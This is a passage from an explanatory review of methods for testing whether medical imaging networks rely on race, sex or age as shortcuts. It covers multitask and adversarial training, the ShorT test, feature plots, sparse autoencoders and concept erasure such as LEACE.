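| Disease only | White | 0.89 | 84% | 22% |
| Disease only | Black | 0.91 | 79% | 15% |
| Joint | White | 0.89 | 86% | 23% |
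| Joint | Black | 0.91 | 74% | 11% |

The AUCs are the same for both networks, but the difference in detection rates between White and Black patients grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. This is what one would expect if joint training had made it easier for the network to adjust its scores for race. On CheXpert, where effusion rates differ less between the two groups (41% and 33%), the change was much smaller. Detection among Black patients fell from 71% to 69%, and false alarms from 16% to 15%. The evidence is only suggestive, because the published confidence intervals account for the sampling of test patients but not for variation between training runs. It does show that a network's AUC can stay the same while its results for two groups change markedly.

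An improvement in AUC would also have been hard to interpret. Extra tasks can improve a backbone by training it to detect features that are useful for every task, such as the outline of the ribs, even if the tasks' answers are unrelated. The tasks can also compete for the backbone's limited capacity, which can hide a benefit.

*Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison using photographs of skin lesions. The training sets had different shares of men and women, but each sex always had equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, so sex could not help to predict malignancy. A network trained only to classify lesions still did worse for women when most or all of its training images came from men. Also training the network to predict sex had no significant effect on this gap. Because malignancy was equally common in both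 sexes, a shortcut based on different disease rates can't explain the gap, and it is unsurprising that joint training didn't significantly change it.

### Does the disease-only network already contain the information?

Glocker and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. A network trained only on disease labels may already recognise race and sex. If so, adding race and sex labels would give it no new information, and its performance would stay the same even if it relied heavily on race and sex.

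Their reply compares how strongly the two networks encode these attributes. If the disease-only network encoded race and sex as strongly as the joint network, a transfer test should predict them about as well as the joint network does. The transfer test's AUC is lower by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex.

This shows that race and sex are harder to read from the disease-only network with a linear layer. It does not show that the network makes its diagnoses without them, because a network can still use weakly encoded information. In the MIMIC-CXR example, a network with no information about a patient's race would start from an effusion rate of about 25%. If some feature raised the chance that the patient was Black from 19% to 50%, the appropriate starting rate would fall to 21.5%. A network with only uncertain information about race can therefore still adjust its diagnoses, though by less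 than one with reliable information.

The reply also depends on the size of a transfer score being meaningful, although Glocker and colleagues argue elsewhere in the same paper that it is not. A gap of 0.17 measures only what explicit race labels added to the features.

A more basic problem is that the joint network is not the one being audited. Its backbone was trained on three tasks, and sex became the largest source of variation in its features, which was not the case in the disease-only network. Even if tests showed that the joint network did not use race when diagnosing disease, the disease-only network has different weights and might still use it. Glocker and colleagues conclude only that they found no strong evidence of race being used.

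### Turning the encoding of age up and down

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) use multitask training to vary how strongly a disease network encodes age. Their method, ShorT, trains many versions of the network, some to encode age more strongly than usual and others to suppress it. If age-related unfairness depends on how strongly the network encodes age, they take this as a sign of shortcut learning.

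Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a network that uses age is not necessarily making a mistake. Unlike most researchers, Brown and colleagues therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

The networks have a disease prediction layer and a small additional network, the age head, that predicts age from the same features. In ordinary training, each step moves a weight against its gradient, which is the direction that increases the error fastest. In ShorT, the step for the backbone combines two gradients:

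change in backbone weights = −η × (disease gradient + λ × age gradient)

η sets the size of the step, and λ is the factor the researchers vary. Suppose the disease task alone would raise a weight by 0.3 and the age task alone would raise it by 2. With λ = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With λ = 0, it rises by 0.3, as in a disease-only network. With λ = −0.1, it rises by only 0.1, because the backbone now moves away from what would help the age head.

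Using a negative factor is called gradient reversal. The age head still learns to predict age as well as it can, while the backbone learns features that make age harder to predict. Researchers call this adversarial training because the two parts have opposing objectives.

Brown and colleagues tested 25 values of λ from −0.1 to 0.1 and trained five networks for each, using different random seeds, for a total of 125 networks per experiment. Their main data were chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, labelled for effusion, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and any abnormality.

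To measure encoding, they discarded the age head and ran a transfer test for age on each backbone. A larger average error, in years, means weaker encoding. Predicting the average age for every patient gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained directly on age reaches 6.4. Disease-only effusion networks fell between the two, at 11.9 years. Varying λ produced networks across most of this range.

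To measure fairness, they asked how the networks' errors change with age. Among patients who have effusion, they fitted a logistic regression for the chance of a positive prediction:

log odds of a positive prediction = c + s₁ × age

The fitted slope s₁ describes how sensitivity changes with age among patients with effusion, and s₀ describes how the false alarm rate changes with age among patients without it. The measure of unfairness, called separation, is the average size of the two slopes, (|s₁| + |s₀|) / 2. It is 0 if neither rate steadily rises or falls with age.

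They convert a separation of s into a percentage difference over ten years with the formula e^(10s) − 1. A separation of 0.01 gives 10.5% per decade, and 0.02 gives 22.1%. They call this a difference in performance, but a logistic slope describes odds, so the percentages are easy to misread. If a network detects 80% of effusions at age 50, the odds of detection are 4 to 1. A 47% increase raises the odds to 5.9 to 1, so the network detects 85% at age 60, a rise of about 5 percentage points rather than 47.

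Finally, they ranked the networks by encoding and by unfairness and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They left out networks that detected disease poorly, which for effusion meant an AUC below 0.8.

### What the correlations show

To check that the test responds to a known shortcut, Brown and colleagues altered the training data. In the original data, patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without it. They created a biased version in which they were more likely to drop older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the difference to 11 years. They also created a balanced version by sampling patients so that the average ages nearly matched. In addition, they applied the test to race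 in networks that detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on CheXpert, and to age in a network that recognises acne in photographs of skin.

| Task | Training data | Measure of encoding | Correlation with unfairness | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | original | error in predicting age | −0.224 | yes |
| Effusion | biased | error in predicting age | −0.668 | yes |
| Effusion | balanced | error in predicting age | 0.116 | no |
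| Cardiomegaly | CheXpert | AUC for race | 0.469 | yes |
| Acne | dermatology clinics | error in predicting age | −0.177 | no |

The correlations have opposite signs because a large error in predicting age means weak encoding, whereas a large AUC for race means strong encoding. The negative correlation for age and the positive correlation for race in the cardiomegaly results both mean that networks with weaker encoding tended to be fairer.

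For effusion, the correlation was strong when the researchers had introduced a large age difference, weak with the original small difference, and absent when they had removed it. Networks trained on the biased data had a higher AUC than those trained on the original data (0.901 against 0.882) when the test data had the same bias. They did worse on the other test sets, as one would expect if they relied on the patients' ages.

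Encoding is a poor measure of use, as a comparison by Brown and colleagues shows. They selected networks that encoded age about equally well, judging by their similar transfer scores (errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting age). The average separation was 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, for networks trained on balanced data, and 0.0384, or 47% per decade, for those trained on biased data.

Cardiomegaly was labelled in about 20% of Black patients and about 12% of White patients, so a network could have used race as a shortcut. Some of the networks that encoded race less strongly were fairer than the disease-only network and just as accurate, which makes the result more convincing because the gain in fairness did not come from worse diagnosis.

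For the acne network, by contrast, Brown and colleagues found no significant relationship between age encoding and unfairness, even though patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels. The acne and effusion results differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest, since the correlations are −0.177 and −0.224. The acne test was also weaker, because age encoding barely changed over a wide range of middle values of λ.

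In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) give results for the other two chest X-ray labels. With biased data, networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair on both labels, as expected. With the original data, atelectasis showed no such relationship, and for the "abnormal" label the correlation was significant in the opposite direction, so networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network may have made too little use of age for this label. The results therefore differed across all three labels on the same X-rays, and it would be a mistake to describe a dataset as having a single age shortcut.

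The supplement also tests ShorT on a task where the answer can be checked. The researchers put a red or green square on images of handwritten digits and trained small networks to tell whether the digit was below five. They could then switch the square's colour to see whether a network relied on it. When colour and label were only weakly correlated, colour was of little use, and ShorT wrongly reported a shortcut in 3 of 50 settings, about the number expected by chance. When the correlation was very strong, it detected the shortcut in all 50. These are easy cases at the two extremes, so they don't show how reliable the test is for a moderate shortcut in a large network.

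### What ShorT cannot establish

ShorT tests a training procedure, not a single network, because its correlation is calculated across more than a hundred networks. A hospital that has bought a finished network would need the training data and code to apply ShorT, and the result would still describe networks trained in the same way rather than the one it bought. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a test that works on a finished model by examining which areas of the image matter to its predictions, but it provides only correlational evidence.

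The method also does not measure the size of a shortcut, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A rank correlation depends only on order. If separation rose steadily from 0.0010 to 0.0011 as encoding became stronger, the correlation would be perfect, but the effect on patients would be negligible.

The test could miss a relationship that changes direction. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports experiments that removed information about sex from the features of networks that detect edema (fluid in the lungs) on CheXpert. The researchers had made the label rarer by dropping half of the positive cases among women. As they strengthened the removal, the gap in error rates between men and women first fell from 0.102 to 0.019 and then rose to 0.048. It rose because features that contain no information about sex lead to equal rates of positive predictions for men and women.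 If the disease is more common in men, equal rates require unequal errors. This study used a different removal method from ShorT's, but the same reversal could happen at the far end of ShorT's range.

Suppressing age can also damage the features the network needs for diagnosis. A network that gives every patient the same answer has no gap between groups, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* describes cases where gaps shrank because diagnosis got worse. In the original effusion data, weaker age encoding slightly improved fairness but reduced overall performance. The cut-off at an AUC of 0.8 removes only the worst networks, so worse diagnosis could explain part of the weak correlation of −0.224. This is less of a concern for the biased data, where the correlation was much stronger and performance fell only slightly.

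In practice, researchers must also know the patients' demographic attributes, have enough patients in each group to measure error rates reliably, and be able to vary the encoding over a wide range. The first two requirements can be hard to meet even with a large public dataset. CheXpert's public validation set contains only nine people who identify as Black, so Brown and colleagues had to divide the data again for their experiment on race.

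A positive ShorT result also shows only a link between encoding an attribute and unequal errors, which is narrower than whether the network uses the attribute. A network could use age in a way that leaves error rates equal, or that makes them highest for both the youngest and the oldest patients, and this measure of separation could miss both cases.

### Why a defeated adversary is not proof of removal

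Gradient reversal appeals to developers as well as auditors as a possible way to remove an attribute and confirm that it is gone. However, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that features can still contain the attribute when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training.

Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet mentioned another user, while training an adversary to predict the author's race, sex or age. The race labels were estimates based on language and location. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time. In the sentiment task, the adversary for race ended at 49.0% accuracy, which is about chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its features, with the same design as the adversary and the same data. It reached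 56.0%, so the features still contained some information about race.

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, without adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but a good deal remained in every case. The adversary's accuracy was around 50% throughout, so it did not show that any information remained. The new classifier predicted race in the sentiment task even more accurately, at 59.7%, on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

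An adversary can fail even when the information it is looking for is still present. Suppose a single feature is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary has learned to read it that way. If the backbone reverses the signs, the adversary misclassifies everyone, yet the feature separates the groups as well as before. The adversary will adapt, but the backbone can change the feature again. The adversary's accuracy during training therefore depends on how well it keeps up with these changes, whereas a new classifier can be trained on features that no longer change.

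Strengthening the adversary helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, but no size worked best in every case. Raising the reversal factor to 5 left the sentiment network with 50% accuracy on its own task. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy for race fell to 54.8%, and with ten, the network could not learn the main task at all. They concluded that developers should not trust the adversary's score but check the features with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

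Later studies have mostly confirmed the warning. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* applied adversarial training to CheXpert with eight strengths and five seeds. New classifiers could still predict sex from the features with an AUC of about 0.95, even though some of the networks had small gaps in error rates. So neither a small gap nor an adversary that fails to predict sex proves that the information has been removed. Penalties that directly push the features of men and women towards the same distribution could bring the AUC for sex close to 0.5, but they lowered the AUC for edema from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82.

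*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same kind of leak in networks that predict age. A simple classifier could still recover much of the information that training was meant to suppress, though less than before. In language models, *BLIND* (2022) reports abandoning adversarial training for its task because it was too unstable. Other researchers have since turned to methods that calculate what to delete from the features instead of training an adversary.

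The older assumption persists in medical imaging. *Stride-Net* (2026), which presents a method for fairer chest X-ray diagnosis, includes an adversary for sensitive attributes. It says that gradient reversal ensures the features are uninformative about these attributes, but gradient reversal only encourages this.

Adversarial training can also seem to work for reasons unrelated to removing information. In a study of skin lesions, Raumanns and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the gap between men and women only when all of the training images came from women. Every image then had the same sex label, so the adversary could not learn to tell the sexes apart, and training against it did not push the backbone to remove information about sex. The gap probably narrowed for some other reason.

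ShorT avoids the main error because Brown and colleagues used a transfer test instead of relying on the age head's own score. Adding one or two hidden layers to the test's linear prediction layer made no material difference to their results.

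## What do plots and clusters of the features reveal?

Researchers can also look at a network's features without training a new classifier on them or changing the network. They pass a few thousand X-rays through the backbone, plot the features, and colour each point by the patient's diagnosis, race, sex or age. Glocker and colleagues reason that if race forms a pattern along the direction that separates diseased from healthy patients, the model may be using race to detect disease. If no such pattern appears, they are cautiously optimistic that the model is not using race this way.

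The plots show the directions in which the features vary most, so they can miss a feature that hardly varies, even if the prediction layer depends mainly on it.

### How to plot 1,024 features

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with new ones, called components, ordered by variance. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most. The second is the direction perpendicular to the first in which they vary most, and so on. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. The first component is their sum divided by √2, with a variance of 1.6, and the second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 0.4. The first component holds 80% of the total variance, so a plot of it alone leaves out 20%.

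Another method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), is designed to keep similar images close together. It converts the distances between points into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a flat surface so that the probabilities there match the originals as closely as possible. The plot often shows distinct clusters, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns against reading anything into the distances between them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that the clusters can look more distinct than they are, and cites real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show.

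Such errors matter when the colours on a plot stand for race. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a study that plotted the genomes of volunteers across the United States using UMAP, a related method, and coloured the points by self-reported race. The plot appeared to show well-defined racial clusters, but their sharp boundaries were an artefact of UMAP. Critics objected that the plot falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

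Glocker and colleagues also used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can detect differences too small to see in a plot. The test compares the share of each group that falls below every possible cut-off and takes the largest difference. If 60% of one group and 50% of another score below 0, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference, the result is 0.10. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups had the same distribution. A result of 0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.0001 with 1,000 patients in each group, but about 0.7 with 100 in each group. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the groups differ, but it doesn't show that the difference is large.

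### Plots of the disease-only and joint networks

Glocker and colleagues resampled the CheXpert test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, then plotted 1,000 patients from each group. In the disease-only network, the first component clearly separated patients with effusion from those with no finding. Race and sex formed no visible pattern in the components, the t-SNE plot or the output scores, even though the transfer test recovered both from the same features. Younger patients grouped together, towards the "no finding" end.

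The joint network, which was also trained on race and sex labels, looked very different. Sex dominated its first component, disease its second, and race its third and fourth. Neither the racial groups nor the sexes differed significantly along the second component. The third and fourth components show that the plots can reveal race when a network encodes it strongly.

Glocker and colleagues also argue that disease, sex and race may be largely unrelated in the outputs because the components are perpendicular. This part of the argument is weak, because PCA produces perpendicular, uncorrelated components from any data. The lack of a significant difference along the disease component is better evidence.

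The statistical tests for the disease-only network are less reassuring than its plots. The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of tests.

| Quantity compared | White and Asian | Asian and Black | Black and White | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Second component | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.25 |
| "No finding" score | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
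| Effusion score | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.24 |

Effusion scores differed between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025). If the test used the same 1,000 patients per group as the plots, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was about 0.10. For two normal distributions with the same spread, that is a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is easy to miss in a cloud of 3,000 points. Glocker and colleagues noticed a slight shift in the curves beside the plot, and they connect it with the lower detection and false-alarm rates among Black patients.

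The test on the effusion score deserves more weight than the tests on the components. The score measures a patient's position along one direction in the space of the 1,024 features. The prediction layer's weights specify this direction exactly, so it doesn't have to be guessed from the variance.

The first component that separates disease may not be the direction the prediction layer uses. In the joint network, men and women did not differ significantly along the disease component (p = 0.38), but their "no finding" scores did (p = 0.00085). Looking only at the component would have missed this difference in the network's output.

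A difference in scores still does not prove that the network uses race. Resampling equalised how often each group had effusion, but not how much fluid the patients had, how technicians took the images or how accurate the labels were. Glocker and colleagues also warn that visual inspection can miss weak correlations. Their tests show that the network's effusion scores are related to race but do not establish why.

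### Stronger patterns in a foundation model

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a model that other researchers trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The model's developers let outsiders submit images and receive features, but do not release the backbone, the network that produces those features. An outside auditor can therefore plot the features but cannot retrain the backbone.

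They compared this model with their own disease-only network on CheXpert images. Along the first three components, 10 of 12 comparisons between racial groups or between men and women were significant in the foundation model, compared with 4 in the disease-only network. Men and women differed along all of the first four components in the foundation model and along none of them in the disease-only network.

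They then trained three disease classifiers on the foundation model's frozen features, and measured accuracy as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For effusion, accuracy among Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average for all subgroups. For "no finding", accuracy among women was 6.8% to 7.8% below average. The disease-only network also did worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, but the shortfall was only about 5%, based on its rounded results.

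Glocker and colleagues conclude that biases in the features led to the unequal accuracy. However, they compared only two backbones, which differed in their training images, training method and overall accuracy. The disease-only network had trained on CheXpert, and all three classifiers built on the foundation model performed worse than it. The foundation model's features may suit these images less well, which could affect some groups more than others even if the classifiers ignored race and sex.

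The plots also show only part of what each model encodes. According to the 2022 preprint of the study by Glocker, Jones and colleagues, the first four components hold 53% of the variance in the disease-only network and 37% in the foundation model. (The text attributes these totals to the first three components, which by its own figures hold 48% and 33%.) The remaining variance is spread over hundreds of unplotted components.

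### Clusters without labels

Some researchers use clusters of the features in place of missing demographic records. In *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024) passed 58,662 CheXpert images through a foundation model called REMEDIS, reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, and clustered the result. Women made up 2.2% of the patients in one cluster and 97.9% in another with a similar range of ages. Neither t-SNE nor the clustering algorithm used the patients' sex, so the match between these clusters and sex is real even if t-SNE exaggerated the gap between them.

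Age groups overlapped much more, but such features can still contain considerable information about age, because a property that changes gradually can vary smoothly across a plot without forming clusters. *Shortcut or Overlap?* reports that linear probes on chest X-ray features from three other foundation models explained 68% to 85% of the variance in patients' ages.

About a quarter of the CheXpert images did not fit into any cluster, and Queiroz and colleagues caution that the clusters may hide small groups of patients. Sampling equally from each cluster still reduced the difference between the shares of men and women in the dataset from 9.2 to 4.7 percentage points. This works because the features encode sex. The experiment did not include a disease classifier, so it provides no evidence about whether one would use that information.

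### Why variance is a poor guide to use

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, x₁ with variance 100 and x₂ with variance 1, and its prediction layer computes the score 0.01x₁ + x₂. Each feature contributes its variance times the square of its weight to the variance of the score.

| Feature | Variance | Share of feature variance | Weight | Contribution to score variance | Share of score variance |
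|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
| x₂ | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 99% |

The first principal component is x₁, which has almost no effect on the score. Suppose x₂ is on average one unit higher in one racial group than in another, while x₁ has the same distribution in both. Their average scores then differ by one unit, or about one standard deviation, but a plot of the first component shows no difference between the groups.

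In this small example, a plot of both components would show the difference. With 1,024 features, the important direction could easily lie beyond the four components in the plots. t-SNE does not necessarily help. In the foundation model study, Glocker and colleagues reduced the features to enough components to retain 99% of the variance before applying t-SNE. In the small example, that step would keep x₁ and discard the feature that determines nearly the whole score.

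*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2, an early language model. After its third block, just 2 of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance in its features. Keeping only eight dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, ruined the model's predictions. The paper proposes multiplying a direction's variance by the sensitivity of the output to that direction, which is the same principle as in the table.

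Variance is still a common measure of importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts that scores concepts by their share of the variance in a layer's features. The paper tests the method by calculating how much the features vary when a property of the image changes. This measures a causal effect on the features, but at an internal layer it doesn't show how much the change affects the prediction.

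### An easy and a hard task in the same network

Researchers need to know what trained networks compute to find out how far variance and use can diverge in them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had one output for an easy task, which gave the value of one input, and a separate output for a hard task, which gave whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks did both tasks perfectly on new data.

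In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the answers to an easy task and a hard task mattered equally to the network's outputs, but the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard answer about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy answer, with no visible sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still did the easy task perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard task fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

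They also confirmed that the network used both kinds of information. For each task, they calculated the average difference between the features for the two possible answers, then added a multiple of this difference to the features or subtracted it from them. They could reverse every answer to one task without changing any answer to the other, unless they made the change extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change because the features for these answers were closer together.

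With t-SNE, the answer to the hard task was somewhat easier to see when the network had learned only one easy task. With more easy tasks, the answer became difficult to find in t-SNE plots too. In an X-ray network, sex or image brightness might similarly dominate a plot while less prominent information affects the diagnosis.

### Why easy tasks take up more variance

One of the two main causes Lampinen and colleagues identified is the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy tasks first, and what they learn first tends to take up more variance. Training a network on the hard task before adding the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy answer still took up more variance.

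The other cause is that a network can compute a hard answer in more ways. To decide whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". These methods produce different intermediate features, and the final answer accounts for only part of their variance. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance related to the hard task's inputs and also trained the hard task first, the gap disappeared.

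The amount of variance a property took up also depended on factors that had little to do with how important a task was. Properties present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly. In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, answers took up more variance if they came earlier in the output or had more possible values.

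The bias does not always favour the easy task. In image networks called ResNets, shape took up more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In some small networks, the bias slightly favoured the hard task when training randomly switched off some of the units. In tests with several objects per image, the differences almost vanished by the penultimate layer. These experiments are therefore not enough to predict whether race or disease will dominate a particular X-ray network, but they show that information taking up a small share of the variance can still play a decisive role in the output.

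### Similarity scores and encrypted features

The same bias affects methods that compare two networks. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between each pair of inputs in each network's representation, then correlates the two sets of distances. Suppose a network represents an easy answer as 3 or −3 and a hard answer as 1 or −1. The squared distance between two inputs is 36 if only their easy answers differ, 4 if only their hard answers differ, and 40 if both do. If all combinations are equally common, these distances correlate at 0.99 with those of a network that represents only the easy answer, and at 0.11 with those of a network that represents only the hard one.

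Lampinen and colleagues found that when a trained network did both an easy and a hard task, its features were very similar to those of a network that did only the easy task and very different from those of a network that did only the hard one. Two networks that did the same two hard tasks could even have features less similar to each other's than to those of a network that did only easy tasks. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of feature vectors instead of how far apart they are, gave similar results. Low similarity between a disease network and a race-recognition network would therefore be poor evidence that the disease network does not use race.

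Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. A toy version for addition encrypts 5 and 7 by adding the secret keys 62 and 81, which gives 67 and 88. Someone who doesn't know the keys can add these numbers to get 155 and keep the last two digits, 55. Someone who knows the keys can add them to get 143, keep the last two digits, 43, and subtract 43 from 55 to recover the correct sum, 12. Full schemes can perform any algebraic calculation on encrypted data.

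With homomorphic encryption, someone without the keys cannot work out the values in the calculation from any of the intermediate numbers. A system can therefore use information that forms no recognisable pattern. No one claims that X-ray networks encrypt a patient's race, and homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may be one reason networks tend to use simpler formats.

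They still think features are worth studying. The easy answers that dominated their plots did affect the outputs, and the networks that looked similar did share some of their computations. They worry that researchers will concentrate on the features that are easiest to find and overlook others that matter. Weighting every direction equally would not solve this, because most directions have no effect on the output. In a network with 1,024 features and 14 disease scores, at least 1,010 independent directions have no effect on any score.

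Changing the features and observing the output gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same methods that favour high-variance features to choose what to change. A large change to one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing the network's behaviour thoroughly, then checking how much of it the known features explain.

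### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that converts the features into a longer list of units, only a few of which are active for any one input, and then reconstructs the features from those units. Researchers hope each unit will correspond to one recognisable property, such as the edge of the optic disc in a photograph of the eye.

Sparse autoencoders also favour high-variance features because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, they learn by minimising the squared error of the reconstruction. In the earlier two-feature example, an autoencoder could ignore x₂ and still explain 99% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of what the paper calls content variance.

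The units can also change from one training run to the next. Across five models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important units recurred between runs, compared with 47% to 63% of all units. Removing the first principal component before training raised the share of the most important units that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. An auditor who finds a "race unit" should therefore check that it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained.

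A sparse autoencoder may also find no unit for information that affects a network's output. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), changing a language model's internal features showed that racial information could affect its mortgage decisions, but sparse autoencoders identified no units related to race. The paper suggests that the information may be spread over many units, or that the autoencoders, with about 16,000 units each, may have been too small to isolate it.

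In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma trained sparse autoencoders on three foundation models, using photographs of the retina. Each autoencoder had 8,192 units, with 48 active for each small patch of an image. Sharma then compared the 20 units that best predicted glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age, with the 20 that best predicted whether a patient was at least 60.

| Foundation model | Units on both lists | Expected by chance |
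|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 7 | 0.3 |
| Dual-IFM | 6 | 0.2 |
| DINOv2 | 2 | 0.1 |

Many units therefore carry information about both glaucoma and age, for which there are several possible explanations. The disease and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, or the units may detect age and predict glaucoma only because patients with glaucoma are older. The chance figures do not distinguish between these explanations, because Sharma obtained them by shuffling patients' ages and sexes, which also breaks any real link between age and disease. A separate test on patients matched for age and sex detected no signal shared by age and the disease itself.

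What a unit predicts also depends on the dataset. The RETFound unit that best predicted age in the original photographs was also one of the best predictors of glaucoma in another dataset, PAPILA, where the healthy patients were younger than those with glaucoma. Someone who tested the unit only on PAPILA could take it for a sign of disease and miss its link to age.

Human judgement can help identify units that respond to something irrelevant. An ophthalmologist examined the images that most strongly activated 19 RETFound units, without knowing what each unit predicted, and judged 13 of the units clinically meaningful. Four of the other six responded to the image border or to poor image quality. This was a small pilot with one reviewer. Also, a unit that responds to a meaningful part of the eye can still carry information about age.

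Sharma also tried to remove demographic information by dropping every unit that correlated with sex or age. For RETFound, this barely lowered a probe's AUC for predicting sex, from 0.559 to 0.551. The AUC for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, fell much further, from 0.823 to 0.762.

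## If the information is deleted and the classifier retrained, what does the lost accuracy mean?

Besides examining a network's features with probes and plots, researchers can delete an attribute from the features and see whether diagnosis gets worse. Usually, they freeze the backbone, remove the information a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute, and train a new disease classifier on what remains. The performance loss is the AUC of a disease classifier trained on the original features minus the AUC of the new one.

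On chest X-rays, erasing patients' sex or race barely lowers accuracy, although the features encode both strongly. This is good evidence that encoding information is different from using it. It does not show that a classifier ignores race, because even a racial shortcut that matters to patients changes the AUC very little. A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, since erasing an attribute can also delete signs of a disease that often accompanies it.

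### How to erase a direction

The simplest method for an attribute with two groups starts from the difference between the groups' average features. Let d be this difference, scaled to length 1. Each patient's features x then lose their component in that direction:

new x = x − (d′x) d

Here d′x is the sum of the products of the matching entries of d and x. Suppose a network has two features, which average (3, 1) for men and (0, 5) for women. Dividing the difference, (3, −4), by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, −0.8). For a patient with features (4, 2), d′x is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, and subtracting 0.8d gives the new features (3.52, 2.64). The same operation moves both group averages to (2.4, 1.8), so men and women no longer differ on average.

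*Null It Out* (2020) instead takes the direction from the weights of a trained linear classifier. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains the classifier to predict the attribute, removes that direction, and repeats both steps on what is left. One round is usually not enough, because several directions can carry part of the information.

Suppose two features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 within each group, and the groups differ by 1 on average on the first feature and not at all on the second. The best linear classifier has weights of (1, −0.6), because the second feature helps to cancel irrelevant variation in the first. Its AUC is 0.81. After that direction is removed, a retrained classifier still reaches 0.62. Removing the new classifier's direction as well leaves nothing of either feature. Removing the direction in which the group averages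 differ instead takes only one step and keeps the second feature.

Iterative projection also removes more than necessary in real networks. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference in averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and disturbed the remaining features less. In a comparison in *LEACE* (2023), 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions from the language network BERT's features, while the paper's own method removed 17. Even after the 20 rounds, a classifier could still partly recover the grammatical tags that they were supposed to erase.

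### What LEACE guarantees

That method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, also makes the group averages equal, but changes the features as little as possible. For two groups, let c be the difference between their averages, m the overall average, and S the covariance matrix of the features. Then

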